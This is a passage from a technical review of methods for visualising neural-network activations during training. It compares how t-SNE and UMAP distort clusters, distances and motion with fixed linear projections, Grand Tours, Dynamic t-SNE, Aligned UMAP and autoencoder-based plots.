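| 30 | ForceAtlas2 | all clusters joined together | 0.06 |

Böhm and colleagues found an equally steady loss of neighbours in the eight other datasets they tried. But stronger attraction helps when the data form a continuous sequence. They placed 20 round clouds of 1,000 points in a row in 50 dimensions, with centres 6 standard deviations apart. From a random start, default t-SNE drew 20 neat clusters but lost their order completely. With an exaggeration of 30, it recovered the row, but the individual clouds were almost invisible. Each plot shows part of the structure, and a reader who saw only one would get the wrong idea of the data.

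People studying training often want to know whether classes form separate groups or blend into each other, but how separate they look in the plot depends on the exaggeration. It is sensible to compare several values. Lekschas, in *Say 👋 to dtour*, describes a tool that varies the exaggeration smoothly to show which clusters appear only under strong repulsion.

The exact neighbour weights matter much less. When Böhm and colleagues replaced t-SNE's probabilities with weights that recorded only whether one point was among another's 15 nearest neighbours, the MNIST plot hardly changed, and the same was true of UMAP. Both methods show which points are near each other, and the other features of their plots are much less reliable.

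### Cluster size, gaps and clumps of noise

Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson (2016), in *How to Use t-SNE Effectively*, tested t-SNE on small artificial datasets with known structure. Two clusters, one ten times as spread out as the other, came out about the same size, as the arithmetic with $\sigma_i$ predicts. They also placed a tight group of 75 points inside a group 50 times as spread out. At perplexity 50, t-SNE drew the outer points as a ring, which a viewer could mistake for a loop in the data.

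In t-SNE plots, the gaps between clusters can depend on the perplexity. In one test with three clusters of 50 points each, one cluster was five times as far from the other two as they were from each other. A perplexity of 50 showed this layout well, but lower values made the clusters look equidistant. With 200 points per cluster, none of the perplexities tested showed the layout well. *scBubbletree*, a paper on an alternative kind of plot, shows the same problem in a dataset of 1.3 million mouse brain cells. Pairs of cells at any given distance in a t-SNE or UMAP plot had widely varying distances in the 20 leading principal components.

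Low perplexity can also produce clusters that aren't in the data. Wattenberg and colleagues sampled 500 points from a single round cloud in 100 dimensions. t-SNE arranged them in distinct clumps at perplexity 2 but scattered them evenly at perplexity 30. A cluster that appears only at one low perplexity is probably noise.

### Initialisation and random seed

Both t-SNE and UMAP improve an initial layout step by step, so the result depends on where they start. The original t-SNE starts with points placed randomly in a tiny cloud. Some later t-SNE programs start with the PCA plot, scaled down to a tiny size. UMAP starts with the layout from Laplacian eigenmaps, which computes positions directly from the neighbour graph.

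The initial positions of the points matter most for the arrangement of whole clusters. Once two clusters share no neighbours, only repulsion acts between them, and it fades quickly with distance. In the force formula, the repulsion between two points is 0.25 at distance 1 and 0.001 at distance 10. Two distant clusters could trade places with little effect on the loss, so optimization does little to move them from where they first formed. t-SNE usually multiplies the attraction by 12 for the first 250 steps, which helps clusters form before gaps open between them.

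Wattenberg and colleagues found that the effect of the seed varies with the data and the settings. They ran t-SNE five times on a trefoil knot, a closed loop of points in three dimensions. At perplexity 2, two runs produced a circle and three broke the loop in different places. At perplexity 50, all five runs were identical apart from rotations and reflections. Fixing the seed makes a plot reproducible but doesn't prevent false breaks, so it's better to run several seeds and trust only the features that recur.

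*Machine Learning for Scientific Visualization* (2025) repeats the common claim that UMAP preserves global structure better than t-SNE. Böhm and colleagues' work suggests that much of any advantage comes from two settings that users can also change in t-SNE. UMAP uses stronger attraction, and it starts from Laplacian eigenmaps instead of random positions. Replacing the eigenmaps with PCA made no visible difference to UMAP on the datasets in their study, so an informed start of either kind may be enough.

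### When do the programs draw clusters that the data lack?

Earlier theory showed that t-SNE separates clusters that are far enough apart in the data. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) proves that the converse is false, so clusters can appear separate in a t-SNE plot without being separate in the data.

Their proof relies on another invariance besides the one to scale. Adding a constant $C$ to every squared distance multiplies each exponential in the formula for $p_{j|i}$ by $e^{-C/2\sigma_i^2}$, and this factor cancels in the division. In the three-neighbour example, the squared distances are 1, 4 and 9. Adding 100 to each changes the distances from 1, 2 and 3 to 10.05, 10.20 and 10.44. All three neighbours are now almost equally far away, but the probabilities are still 0.81, 0.18 and 0.01.

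One can make such a change by moving each point the same distance along a new axis of its own. Bergam and colleagues use this to build impostors for any dataset. They measure cluster separation by the silhouette score, which compares each point's average distance to its own cluster with its average distance to the nearest other cluster. The score is close to 1 for tight, well-separated clusters and around 0 when there is no separation. They prove that data with a score arbitrarily close to 0 can produce a t-SNE plot with a perfect score of 1, and that this plot can even be the best possible one for those data. They also made an impostor of a real dataset of 2,638 cells. The distances in the impostor were almost uniform, but its t-SNE plot was practically indistinguishable from the original's.

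The impostor kept the order of all the distances, so each cell had the same nearest neighbours as before. The plot therefore correctly showed which cells were near each other, but it was misleading about how much nearer they were than other cells.

UMAP is not exactly invariant in this way. In the example, adding 100 to the squared distances changes its weights slightly, from 1, 0.41 and 0.17 to 1, 0.46 and 0.13. Consistent with this, Bergam and colleagues found that UMAP drew the impostor with the same clusters in somewhat different positions.

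t-SNE's invariance to adding a constant to every squared distance can be useful. Independent noise with standard deviation $s$ in each of a layer's $D$ units adds about $2Ds^2$ to every squared distance. Because t-SNE ignores that constant, it can reveal groups that the noise would otherwise hide. But we can't tell from the plot whether t-SNE has removed noise or magnified a trivial difference.

t-SNE and UMAP plots are least reliable when all the data points are nearly equidistant. Bergam and colleagues prove that any layout t-SNE can settle into for one dataset is also one it can settle into for some dataset arbitrarily close to equidistant. When they changed the squared distances among 200 equidistant points by at most 1%, t-SNE produced completely different plots, and UMAP was just as unstable on the same data. Late in a classifier's training, if the remaining variation within a class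 is mostly noise in hundreds of dimensions, the inputs in that class are nearly equidistant too. This casts doubt on the arrangement of dots within a class.

Li and Mossel show that the best t-SNE plot of four or more exactly equidistant points puts them all on a single spot. The $p_{ij}$ are all equal, and placing every dot on the same spot makes the $q_{ij}$ equal too, so the divergence is zero. Any other layout with zero divergence would need equidistant dots, and at most three dots in a plane can be equidistant. They also prove a similar collapse, with a fixed $\sigma$, for random points on a high-dimensional sphere. A user may not notice the collapse, because plotting software enlarges the layout to fill the window.

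However, t-SNE programs stop at a local optimum, which may be more informative than the global one. Li and Mossel suggest this as one way to reconcile their result with the theorems that t-SNE separates real clusters. Those theorems mostly assume that the early exaggeration factor grows with the number of points, but in practice it stays at 12. Li and Mossel's simulations also showed that the layout changes considerably after the early exaggeration phase.

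A single unusual input can also spoil a plot. Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two clusters in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE separated the clusters cleanly. Adding one point at the overall mean made the clusters disappear from the t-SNE plot but hardly changed the PCA plot. In so many dimensions, nearly every point is closer to the mean than to any other point. With a standard deviation of 1 in each dimension, points lie about 45 from their cluster's centre but about 63 from each other. If a point's 399 other neighbours were all exactly the same distance from it, t-SNE at perplexity 30 would assign the added point about 55% of that point's neighbour probability.

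They obtained a milder version of this with a language model's representation of 2,225 news articles in five topics. Adding 220 points of this kind halved the silhouette score of the t-SNE plot. Adding 1,100 distant outliers left the clusters intact, but the plot hid the outliers. t-SNE gives every point neighbours on the page, so it drew the outliers as part of the existing clusters. PCA is much safer for spotting anomalous inputs.

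These cases are constructed, so they don't show how often a trained layer resembles an impostor, but they are enough to rule out using a t-SNE plot alone as evidence of how well separated two classes are.

### The elephant dispute

The most widely discussed criticism of both methods came from biology, where each point is a cell and its coordinates are the activity of thousands of genes. *The specious art of single-cell genomics* (Chari and Pachter, 2023) compared t-SNE and UMAP plots of several such datasets with the original data. It measured how far each cell's 30 nearest neighbours in the plot differed from those in the data, using the Jaccard distance, which is the fraction of cells in the two lists combined that appear in only one of them. The average was consistently above 0.7. At a distance of 0.7, two lists of equal length still have 46% of their neighbours in common.

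The plots also distorted larger structure. Chari and Pachter ranked the cell types by their distance from one another in the plots, and these rankings correlated at 0.4 or less with the rankings in the original data. They also found millions of small groups of cells in which all the cells were equally distant from one another. This distance was small in some groups and large in others, but after UMAP the close groups looked just as scattered as the distant ones. When they used UMAP to place uniformly random points into an existing plot of cells, the random points took on the shape of the cell data.

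Their best-known demonstration was a neural network called Picasso, which fits any dataset into a chosen outline, such as an elephant. In their tests, the elephant preserved distances between and within cell types about as well as t-SNE and UMAP did. They concluded that the shapes in such plots are arbitrary and that the plots are counterproductive for exploring data.

Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reproduced those scores on the same three datasets but objected that both measure how well distances are preserved, on which two-dimensional PCA did best, and not whether the plot keeps cell types apart. They therefore checked how often a cell's ten nearest neighbours in the plot were of the same type, and found it was above 90% for t-SNE and UMAP and below 62% for PCA and the elephant. t-SNE and UMAP also kept more than 15% of the exact neighbours,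 compared with less than 5% for the other two. The cell types came from clustering the same data, which could favour methods that draw clusters, so they repeated the comparison on simulated cells with known types and reached the same conclusion.

This refutes the claim that t-SNE is as arbitrary as an elephant-shaped plot, but it does not refute most of Chari and Pachter's other findings. Lause and colleagues addressed only the elephant argument, and they agree that the plots distort distances and shouldn't be used for quantitative analysis. A shorter reply, Herring and Lister's *The specious use of nearest neighbors for evaluating data structure retention* (2025), criticizes the nearest-neighbour comparison instead.

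In Lause and colleagues' tests, t-SNE and UMAP kept fewer than 40% of each point's nearest neighbours in the original data, although over 90% of its neighbours in the plot were of the same type as the point. Two adjacent points in a plot therefore probably belong to the same group, but they are often not nearest neighbours in the original data.

t-SNE and UMAP gave the cell types much higher silhouette scores than the original data did. Lause and colleagues take this as a sign that distances in thousands of dimensions are too noisy to be worth preserving, but Bergam and colleagues' impostors suggest that the methods could equally be exaggerating the separation. Deciding between these explanations requires measuring the separation in the original space. Checking that the clusters found by an algorithm look distinct in the plot isn't enough because, as Chari and Pachter point out, common software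 gives the same neighbour graph to both the clustering and the plotting program.

In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) cite Chari and Pachter when they warn that UMAP loses global structure and evens out density. They limit their conclusions to large-scale patterns that depend on which points are near each other in both the plot and the data.

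## Do fixed linear projections show the learning of classes better than t-SNE and UMAP?

For the outputs of a small classifier, a fixed linear projection shows more clearly than t-SNE and UMAP when the network learns each class. The advantage is much weaker in hidden layers, where no axis corresponds to a class. Part of the advantage comes from using the same map throughout training, which some nonlinear methods can also do.

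The main case for linear projections comes from *Visualizing Neural Networks with the Grand Tour* (Li, Zhao and Scheidegger, 2020). They trained small convolutional networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale images of ten kinds of clothing), recorded the networks' activations over 99 epochs, and compared linear projections of the activations with t-SNE and UMAP plots.

### A handle for each class

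Most of their plots show the softmax layer, the last layer of a classifier. It turns the network's ten scores into ten positive numbers that add up to 1, which we can read as the network's confidence in each class. So this layer has only ten axes, and we know what each one means.

In the linear projection $Y=XW$, let $w_k$ be row $k$ of $W$. An image with confidences $p_1,\dots,p_{10}$ lands at

$$y=p_1w_1+p_2w_2+\dots+p_{10}w_{10}.$$

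An image lands on $w_k$ if the network gives class $k$ a probability of 1, and halfway between two of these points if it gives each of their classes a probability of 1/2. Li, Zhao and Scheidegger draw the ten points $w_k$ as handles that the user can drag, a technique they call direct manipulation. Dragging a handle changes one row of $W$, and tools of this kind then adjust the other rows so that the columns stay at right angles with length 1.

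$W$ does not depend on the data, so the user can keep it fixed while the network trains. t-SNE and UMAP do not use a projection matrix that could be kept fixed in this way.

Choosing $W$ by hand requires knowing which classes to look at. For users who don't know, the researchers use the Grand Tour, which Asimov introduced in 1985. It shows $Y_t=XA_t$. *Casting Multiple Shadows* (2020) defines $A_t$ as a projection that moves smoothly from one randomly chosen view to the next. The viewer sees the cloud of points slowly rotate and eventually sees it from nearly every side. PCA, the obvious alternative, has trouble in the softmax layer because of the near-ties between directions described earlier. The rotation is independent of the training, so the viewer can stop rotating and play through the epochs, or stop at one epoch and rotate.

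User control of projections is older than the Grand Tour. *New and simplified manual controls for projection and slice tours* (2022) traces it to PRIM-9, an early graphics system in which users rotated the coordinate axes.

### Digits 1 and 7

The training loss of the MNIST network went almost flat around epochs 14 and 21 and then dropped again. Li, Zhao and Scheidegger plotted the loss separately for each digit and found that the network learned eight of the digits early, but began to recognise 1s only at epoch 14 and 7s only at epoch 21.

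A fixed linear projection of the softmax layer shows both events. The 1s move towards their handle at epoch 14 and the 7s towards theirs at epoch 21, while the digits that the network had already learned should move little. The two events are hard to find in the t-SNE, Dynamic t-SNE (a variant that limits how far points move between epochs) and UMAP plots because all the points move. The clearest sign in the UMAP plots is that the 1s change from a cluster at the bottom at epoch 13 to a tentacle-like shape at epoch 14.

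The nonlinear plots also show change where there is little. The network starts to stabilise at epoch 30, yet the t-SNE and UMAP plots look quite different at epochs 30, 31 and 32, and keep changing up to epoch 99. Someone who had only these plots might think the network was still reorganising its classes.

This is one network with two unusually sudden events, and the researchers acknowledge that the loss for each digit reveals both of them without any projection. The projection is more valuable if it can also alert someone who wasn't looking for 1s and 7s. Would a randomly chosen view do that? If a point moves in $D$ dimensions, a random two-dimensional view keeps on average $2/D$ of the squared length of the movement, and the chance that it keeps less than a tenth of the length is

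$$1-0.99^{(D-2)/2}.$$

The softmax layer has ten dimensions, so this chance is only 4%, and nearly any view shows a good part of the jump. The viewer still has to notice it among dots of ten colours.

### Filled and empty triangles

The Fashion-MNIST network confuses sandals, sneakers and ankle boots. To see how, Li, Zhao and Scheidegger used the Grand Tour and direct manipulation to find a view in which the three classes form a triangle. If the three handles sit at the corners of an equilateral triangle and the other seven sit at its centre, each corner must be $\sqrt{2/3}$, or about 0.82, from the centre, because the columns of $W$ have length 1. The sides are then $\sqrt2$ long, which is the true distance between two classes in the softmax layer, so this view doesn't distort the three classes.

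A shoe with confidences of ½, ½ and 0 lies on an edge of this triangle, and one with ⅓, ⅓ and ⅓ lies in the centre. At epochs 5 and 10, some points lay near the centre, so the network was confusing all three classes at once. In later epochs the centre was empty and the points lay along the edges, mainly between sandals and sneakers and between sneakers and ankle boots, so the network was confusing only two classes at a time. The points for pullovers, coats and shirts, by contrast, filled their triangle.

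UMAP kept the three kinds of shoe apart from the other classes, but its plots didn't distinguish the two kinds of confusion. t-SNE wrongly split the classes into separate clusters, though the researchers say poorly chosen settings might be the cause.

Another network's errors are consistent with the triangle. Hoyt and Owen (2021), in *Probing neural networks with t-SNE, class-specific projections and a guided tour*, report how a ResNet50 labelled the Fashion-MNIST test images, 1,000 per class. It confused sneakers with ankle boots 51 times and sandals with sneakers 23 times, but sandals with ankle boots only 7 times. The linear projection can also show whether the network was undecided between two classes or three, which these counts can't show because they include only the final labels.

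An image that the network confidently labels "bag" also lands in the centre of the triangle, where it looks like a case of three-way confusion. This hardly matters for shoes, because in Hoyt and Owen's table only one shoe in 3,000 received a label that wasn't a shoe. It could matter a lot for other classes. For instance, the network labels many shirts as T-shirts, and in a view made for pullovers, coats and shirts, these would look like three-way confusion unless the T-shirt handle was placed away from the centre.

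### Data-visual correspondence

Li, Zhao and Scheidegger explain these results by a principle they call data-visual correspondence. The size of a change in the picture should match the size of the change in the data. At epoch 14 the data changed a lot for one digit, but the t-SNE and UMAP plots changed everywhere, because each point's position in them depends on all the others.

Fixed linear projections satisfy only half of the principle, because all the motion they show is real but they can miss some. In the triangle of shoes, the handles for pullovers and coats are both in the centre. If the network suddenly learned to tell pullovers from coats, thousands of images would switch between the two classes without their dots moving.

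The softmax layer hides some changes before the projection is applied. With two classes, a lead of 5 in the score gives a confidence of 99.3% and a lead of 20 gives practically 100%, so two images with very different scores land in almost the same place. Li, Zhao and Scheidegger saw this when they altered 89 images of 8s step by step until the network classified them as 0s. In the softmax layer, the altered images ended up with the genuine 0s. One layer earlier, before the softmax, they stayed near the boundary between the two classes and formed a plane separate from the genuine 0s.

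### Is it the linearity or the fixed map?

In the MNIST comparison, the linear view differs from t-SNE and UMAP both in being linear and in using the same projection at every epoch, whereas t-SNE and UMAP start afresh each time. Vernier, Garcia and colleagues (2020), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Time-Dependent Multidimensional Projection Techniques*, help to separate these two differences. They tested nine methods on ten datasets that change over time, including the ten-dimensional last hidden layer of a CIFAR-10 network over 30 epochs. They compared how far each point moved at each step in the data with how far it moved in the projection. The table gives the correlation between the two distances, along with neighbourhood preservation, both averaged over the datasets.

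| Method | Correlation of movements | Neighbourhood preservation |
|---|---|---|
| PCA, fitted once to all times | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| Variational autoencoder, trained once | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| t-SNE, one layout for all times | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| PCA, refitted at each time | 0.31 | 0.49 |
| UMAP, one layout for all times | 0.26 | 0.39 |
| Dynamic t-SNE | 0.18 | 0.41 |
| UMAP, refitted at each time | 0.12 | 0.54 |
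| t-SNE, refitted at each time | 0.02 | 0.57 |

A variational autoencoder is a neural network that learns to compress each data point into a few numbers, here two, and to rebuild the point from them. It is nonlinear but fixed once trained, and it did nearly as well as PCA fitted once. Refitting PCA at each step reduced its correlation by almost half. Vernier and colleagues attribute this to components that swap places or change direction between steps, which makes the picture flip or rotate.

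Keeping the map fixed seems to matter at least as much as making it linear. Linearity still helps, because refitted PCA did much better than refitted t-SNE or UMAP. These results are averages over very mixed data, including football statistics and drawings. The scores depended more on the dataset than on the method, so I would not give much weight to small differences between rows.

As the last column shows, t-SNE refitted at each step kept neighbours best, although it was the worst at showing movement. Of the methods compared here, it is therefore the best-supported choice for seeing which images the network represents similarly at one epoch.

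### Hidden layers

The argument for fixed projections is much weaker one layer further back. A hidden layer may have 512 units, none with a known meaning, so there are no class handles to drag. Random views don't help much either, because by the formula above, a random view of 512 dimensions has a 92% chance of hiding more than nine tenths of a given movement. Reducing the layer to 25 directions first, as Raghu and colleagues did with theirs, lowers that chance to 11% and makes a tour practical again.

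Rotation is the other difficulty. In the softmax layer, an image can't move from one axis to another unless the network's answer changes. In a hidden layer it sometimes can, as the quarter turn in the four-input example showed, and a fixed projection then displays a large change that the next layer may undo. Li, Zhao and Scheidegger regard rotations as far less important than stretches and nonlinear steps, so a fixed view of a hidden layer can fail by their own principle.

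They deal with rotation when moving from one layer to the next. Let $M$ be the matrix of weights between two layers, so that activations $x$ become $xM$. The singular value decomposition splits this into a rotation, a stretch and another rotation:

$$xM=xU\Sigma V^{\top}.$$

The Grand Tour passes through all rotations anyway, so it can show $xU$ for the first layer and $xU\Sigma$ for the second. The step between them only stretches each coordinate by its own factor. For example, a layer that reverses the sign of both its inputs is a half turn. If we move each point in a straight line from $x$ to $-x$, all the points collide at the origin on the way, but after the alignment no point moves.

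After aligning the layers of the Fashion-MNIST network this way, Li, Zhao and Scheidegger traced the separation of shoes from other clothing back to layer 5. Their alignment requires layers that follow one another in a single chain, and they leave networks with branches to further research. It also requires knowing $M$, and no such matrix connects a layer at epoch 13 to the same layer at epoch 14, so the method doesn't solve the problem for training.

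The problem is more serious in some networks than in others. Many hidden layers end with a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. A rotation would usually make some activations negative, so the representation in such a layer can't rotate freely. Successive checkpoints are also similar, which limits the problem over short stretches of training, but not necessarily over a whole run.

In *Comparing Deep Neural Nets with UMAP Tour* (2021), a later paper by two of the three researchers, Li and Scheidegger reduce each layer to 15 dimensions with UMAP and show the result with the Grand Tour. They match two sets of activations $X$ and $Z$ by Procrustes alignment, which gives the best rotation as $Q=UV^{\top}$, where $X^{\top}Z=U\Sigma V^{\top}$ is a singular value decomposition. This alignment needs no weight matrix, so it works for any two layers, even from different networks. They argue that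 in very wide layers PCA may need more dimensions than a browser can animate, and that UMAP summarises the relations between images in fewer.

Their measurements also show that a two-dimensional UMAP plot leaves out structure. For a GoogLeNet layer with 40,768 dimensions, UMAP's loss improved a lot when they used four dimensions instead of two, somewhat more up to eight, and hardly at all beyond that. They also saved GoogLeNet every quarter of an epoch as it trained on ImageNet. In the resulting tour, the images start as a single blob and split into regions for related classes, and the dogs form one group before dividing into smaller clusters. This plausibly shows the network learning coarse classes before fine ones, but they don't compare it with a linear view of the same run.

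*DeepVisualInsight* (2022) offers more direct evidence against PCA in hidden layers. It proposes a neural network that draws the plots, and compares it with older methods on the 512-dimensional layer before the output of a ResNet18, at the first, middle and last epochs of training. UMAP beat two-dimensional PCA at preserving both each image's 15 nearest neighbours and the nearest points on the boundaries between classes, which matter for seeing which images the classifier is unsure about. t-SNE kept the most neighbours among the training images but did worse than UMAP at the boundaries. PCA's poor result is expected, because two dimensions can show little of the arrangement of ten equidistant classes. The test did not include a hand-chosen projection, though nobody could choose one for 512 unlabelled axes without some method for finding it.

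### Two kinds of bag

Hoyt and Owen used the class labels to find a linear projection. They compared t-SNE with linear projections in two networks, a VGG network trained on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet50 pretrained on ImageNet and then trained on Fashion-MNIST. They examined the layers of the finished networks rather than the epochs of training, so their results show how class separation changes with depth, but not when it developed during training.

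For each class $k$, they ran PCA on the activations of that class alone and took the first component, $\theta_k$, as the class's axis. Plotting $X\theta_k$ against $X\theta_j$ shows where all the images lie along the axes of classes $k$ and $j$. They recomputed the axes at every layer, so the projections are linear but not fixed.

t-SNE gave a good overview of the ResNet50. Trousers were already separate at layer 17, sandals came apart from the other footwear by layer 69, and the different tops separated only at the very end, at layer 173. The plots also contained a surprise. Up to layer 49, the bags formed two distant clusters, one of purses with a strap standing well above the bag and one of clutches and satchels. The clusters had joined by about layer 91 and seemed to have merged by layer 163 or 173. The training rewarded the network only for recognising bags, so it had no reason to keep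 the two kinds apart.

The histogram along the bags' own axis had two humps, for the same two groups. In the middle layers, the histogram along the sandals' axis also had two humps, one for flat sandals and one for high heels, which t-SNE had not clearly separated. The trousers did not divide into groups. So in this network, the linear projection showed every division that t-SNE had shown within these classes, as well as the one among the sandals.

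The class axes also show angles, which t-SNE doesn't preserve. In the VGG network, trucks had positive values on the car axis at layer 30 and negative ones at layer 46. The layers in between had pushed the two similar classes to opposite sides.

The comparison isn't quite fair, because the linear projection uses the class labels and t-SNE doesn't. Li, Zhao and Scheidegger's triangle has the same advantage, because they knew which three classes to spread out. Both results support linear projections for someone who already has a question about particular classes, but they are weaker evidence for using them to explore a network without one. Hoyt and Owen also tried exploring this way, with random tours through the space spanned by the ten class axes. They could see ten comet-shaped groups around a common core but little about how the groups were related, and they found tours between chosen pairs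 of classes much easier to interpret.

### Steering the view

A user study supports their preference for chosen views. In *A Study on a User-Controlled Radial Tour for Variable Importance*, Spyrison, Cook and Marriott (2023) asked 108 people online which variables separated two clusters in artificial data with four or six dimensions. Each person used PCA plots, a grand tour and a radial tour, in which the user picks a variable and watches its contribution to the projection shrink and grow. In the simplest condition, the accuracy score was about 0.10 with PCA. The radial tour raised it by 0.14 and the grand tour by 0.06, though the grand tour's gain was not statistically significant. The radial tour's gain nearly disappeared when the separation was spread unevenly over two variables.

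Spyrison and colleagues left out t-SNE and UMAP because those methods make it hard to interpret individual variables. Their study therefore supports letting users steer a linear view, but it doesn't show that linear views are better than nonlinear ones. Six dimensions is also closer to the size of a softmax layer than to that of a hidden layer.

One can use tours to check a nonlinear plot instead of replacing it. *dtour* (2026), the paper on Lekschas's tool, compares a UMAP plot of 276,000 mouse brain cells with a tour through the eight principal components used as UMAP's input. One type of cell formed a single group throughout the tour but two distant clusters in UMAP, which is a good reason to distrust the split. The paper also treats a group of blood cells as suspect because it was isolated in UMAP but not in the tour. This inference is weaker, because clusters that are well separated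 in eight dimensions can overlap in every pair of components on display, just as ten equidistant classes overlap when PCA draws them as a decagon. Before dismissing such a cluster, one should measure its distance from the others in all eight dimensions.

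## How can a nonlinear picture stay comparable from one epoch to the next?

Linear projections show training well largely because they use the same map at every epoch, and nonlinear methods can partly imitate this. Researchers have tried penalising movement of the dots between epochs, training a neural network to place the dots, and tying the axes to known quantities. These remedies remove much of the false motion, but most of them make the plot depend on more than the current epoch's activations. This can hide a sudden change or make it appear too early.

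### Why separate runs do not line up

Procrustes alignment can undo a rotation or reflection between separate t-SNE or UMAP plots, but it can't correct for distant clusters swapping positions, a change that hardly affects either method's loss.

Suppose that clusters A, B, C and D sit at the corners of a square with sides of length 2, and that C and D swap corners in the next epoch's plot. The squared distances between the old and new positions add up to 8, and aligning the new plot with the old one by rotation or reflection does not lower this sum. Two clusters still appear to cross the page, even if the data has not changed. In *Visualizing the Hidden Activity of Artificial Neural Networks*, Rauber, Fadel and colleagues rejected alignment because small changes in the data often make t-SNE rearrange whole clusters.

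Starting each epoch's t-SNE run from the previous epoch's layout can show changes that didn't happen in the network. *Visualizing Time-Dependent Data Using Dynamic t-SNE* (Rauber, Falcão and Telea, 2016) demonstrates this with 100 identical copies of a network's activations for 2,000 MNIST images after one epoch. Rauber and colleagues ran 1,000 steps of t-SNE on each copy, starting from the previous copy's result. The plots changed considerably between the first copy and the fiftieth, as if the network were still learning, because t-SNE had kept improving the same layout over 50,000 steps. Small changes continued after that.

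Another option is to run t-SNE once on all epochs together. Rauber, Fadel and colleagues did this with 2,000 MNIST images at six epochs between 0 and 100, which gave 12,000 dots. They connected each image's dots into a trail. The dots from early epochs ended up in the middle of the plot, although t-SNE had no information about which epoch they came from. Using a single layout avoids false motion from refitting. However, 100 epochs would give 200,000 dots and 100 times as many pairs to compare as 100 separate runs. Dots from other epochs also take up space, so a plot of one epoch alone has gaps that may not exist in its data.

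Whatever the method, the sequence of plots should include the untrained network. In t-SNE plots made separately before and after training from a fully connected network's last hidden layer, the share of a dot's six nearest neighbours that belonged to its own class rose from 84% to 98%. A viewer who saw only the later plot might credit training with separating digits that were already mostly separate.

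### Penalties on movement

Dynamic t-SNE fits the plots for all $T$ epochs at the same time. It minimises

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}C_t+\frac{\lambda}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\lVert y_i^{(t)}-y_i^{(t+1)}\rVert^2 ,$$

where $C_t$ is the ordinary t-SNE loss at epoch $t$ and $y_i^{(t)}$ is the position of input $i$ on the page. The second term pulls each dot towards the midpoint between its positions one epoch earlier and one epoch later. This adds little to the running time of separate t-SNE runs.

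The penalty does not depend on how far an input's activations moved. Rauber and colleagues chose this because rotating the representation moves all the activations without changing what t-SNE shows.

The researchers tested the method on ten artificial clusters in 100 dimensions, moving every point 10% closer to its cluster's centre at each step. A faithful sequence would show the clusters tightening in place. The clusters drifted without the penalty ($\lambda=0$), but stayed in place and tightened with $\lambda=0.1$. The same penalty also smoothed the plots of a network learning to read photographed house numbers. The true motion there was unknown, so the researchers could not tell how much of the remaining variation was real.

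A simplified model shows what the penalty does to a sudden change. Let one dot have a preferred position $a_t$ at each epoch, and replace the t-SNE loss with the squared distance from it:

$$\sum_t (y_t-a_t)^2+\lambda\sum_t (y_{t+1}-y_t)^2 .$$

The best $y_t$ is a weighted average of the preferred positions at all epochs, with weights that shrink geometrically into the past and the future. Suppose the preferred position jumps from 0 to 1 between two epochs in the middle of a long run. Between those two epochs, the dot moves only

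$$k=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+4\lambda}} ,$$

and it covers half of the remaining distance before the jump. If the preferred position instead jitters independently at each epoch, the typical movement between epochs shrinks to $k^{3/2}$ of its original size.

| $\lambda$ | Movement before the jump | Movement at the jump | Jitter that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 8% | 85% | 78% |
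| 2 | 33% | 33% | 19% |
| 20 | 44% | 11% | 4% |

The penalty reduces jitter more than it reduces the jump, so it makes the jump easier to detect. But at $\lambda=20$, what is left of the jump looks like a slow drift over many epochs, and at $\lambda=0.1$, most of the jitter remains. These values of $\lambda$ don't carry over to Dynamic t-SNE, where the forces between dots weaken with distance.

Rauber and colleagues point out that in Dynamic t-SNE, clear separation in later plots also improves the separation in earlier ones. Classes can therefore appear to separate before the network has learned to distinguish them, which is a serious problem when the plots are used to tell when learning happened. This may partly explain why Dynamic t-SNE obscured the epochs at which the MNIST network learned 1s and 7s. Rauber and colleagues recommend comparing plots made with $\lambda=0$ and with a low positive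 value. If a jump shrinks under the penalty, one can check whether it was real by measuring how far the inputs moved in the original activations.

In Vernier and colleagues' benchmark, Dynamic t-SNE tracked movement only modestly better than separate t-SNE runs and preserved neighbours somewhat less well. Telea co-wrote both the benchmark and the Dynamic t-SNE paper, so bias against the method is unlikely to explain the result.

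Aligned UMAP applies the same idea to UMAP. It fits all epochs at once and limits the distance between an input's positions at adjacent epochs. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2022) built *NeuroMapper*, a browser tool that uses Aligned UMAP to show how four blocks of a ResNet-50 represent 10,000 CIFAR-10 images during training. They suggest that the tool can reveal overfitting, because single classes broke up into several clusters in their overfitted network. They report no measurements to support this, and UMAP can split a group that is continuous in the data.

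The fitting takes some time; ten aligned plots of a small dataset of handwritten digits took 57 seconds in umap-learn's *How to use AlignedUMAP*. Users can change the strength of the alignment, which CZ Biohub's *grassp.tl.aligned_umap*, a wrapper for AlignedUMAP, sets to 0.002 by default. The trade-off between smoothness and sensitivity applies here too, so anyone who publishes such a plot should report the setting.

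In UMAP Tour, Li and Scheidegger fit 15-dimensional embeddings with UMAP's usual loss and align them afterward, so later epochs can't influence earlier ones. The extra dimensions should make this alignment more effective. If clusters A, B, C and D sit at the corners of a regular tetrahedron instead of a square, swapping C and D is a reflection, which Procrustes alignment undoes completely. The same is true of swapping any two of ten equidistant clusters in nine or more dimensions. But UMAP doesn't place clusters at exactly equal distances, so some false motion may remain.

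Li and Scheidegger checked the aligned embeddings by using them to compute the similarity between layers of four convolutional networks. These similarities correlated at 0.90 to 0.96 with linear CKA on the original activations. This suggests that the embeddings keep the broad relationships between layers, but the test did not compare epochs.

### Neural networks that draw the plot

*DeepVisualInsight* uses an autoencoder. The encoder turns a layer's 512 activations into a position on the page, and the decoder turns any position back into 512 activations. The tool runs the classifier's last layer on the decoded activations to predict a class for every position, so it can colour the background by class and leave the boundaries white.

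The method trains a new autoencoder for each epoch, starting from the weights of the previous one. Its loss is

$$L=L_{\text{UMAP}}+L_{\text{rec}}+0.3\,L_{\text{time}} .$$

The first term is UMAP's loss, applied to the images and to artificial points on the boundaries between classes. The program makes each boundary point by blending two images that the classifier assigns to different classes, searching for a mixture at which the classifier's two highest scores are nearly equal. Including these points helps the encoder keep images near the right boundaries.

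The second term measures how well the decoder recovers the activations:

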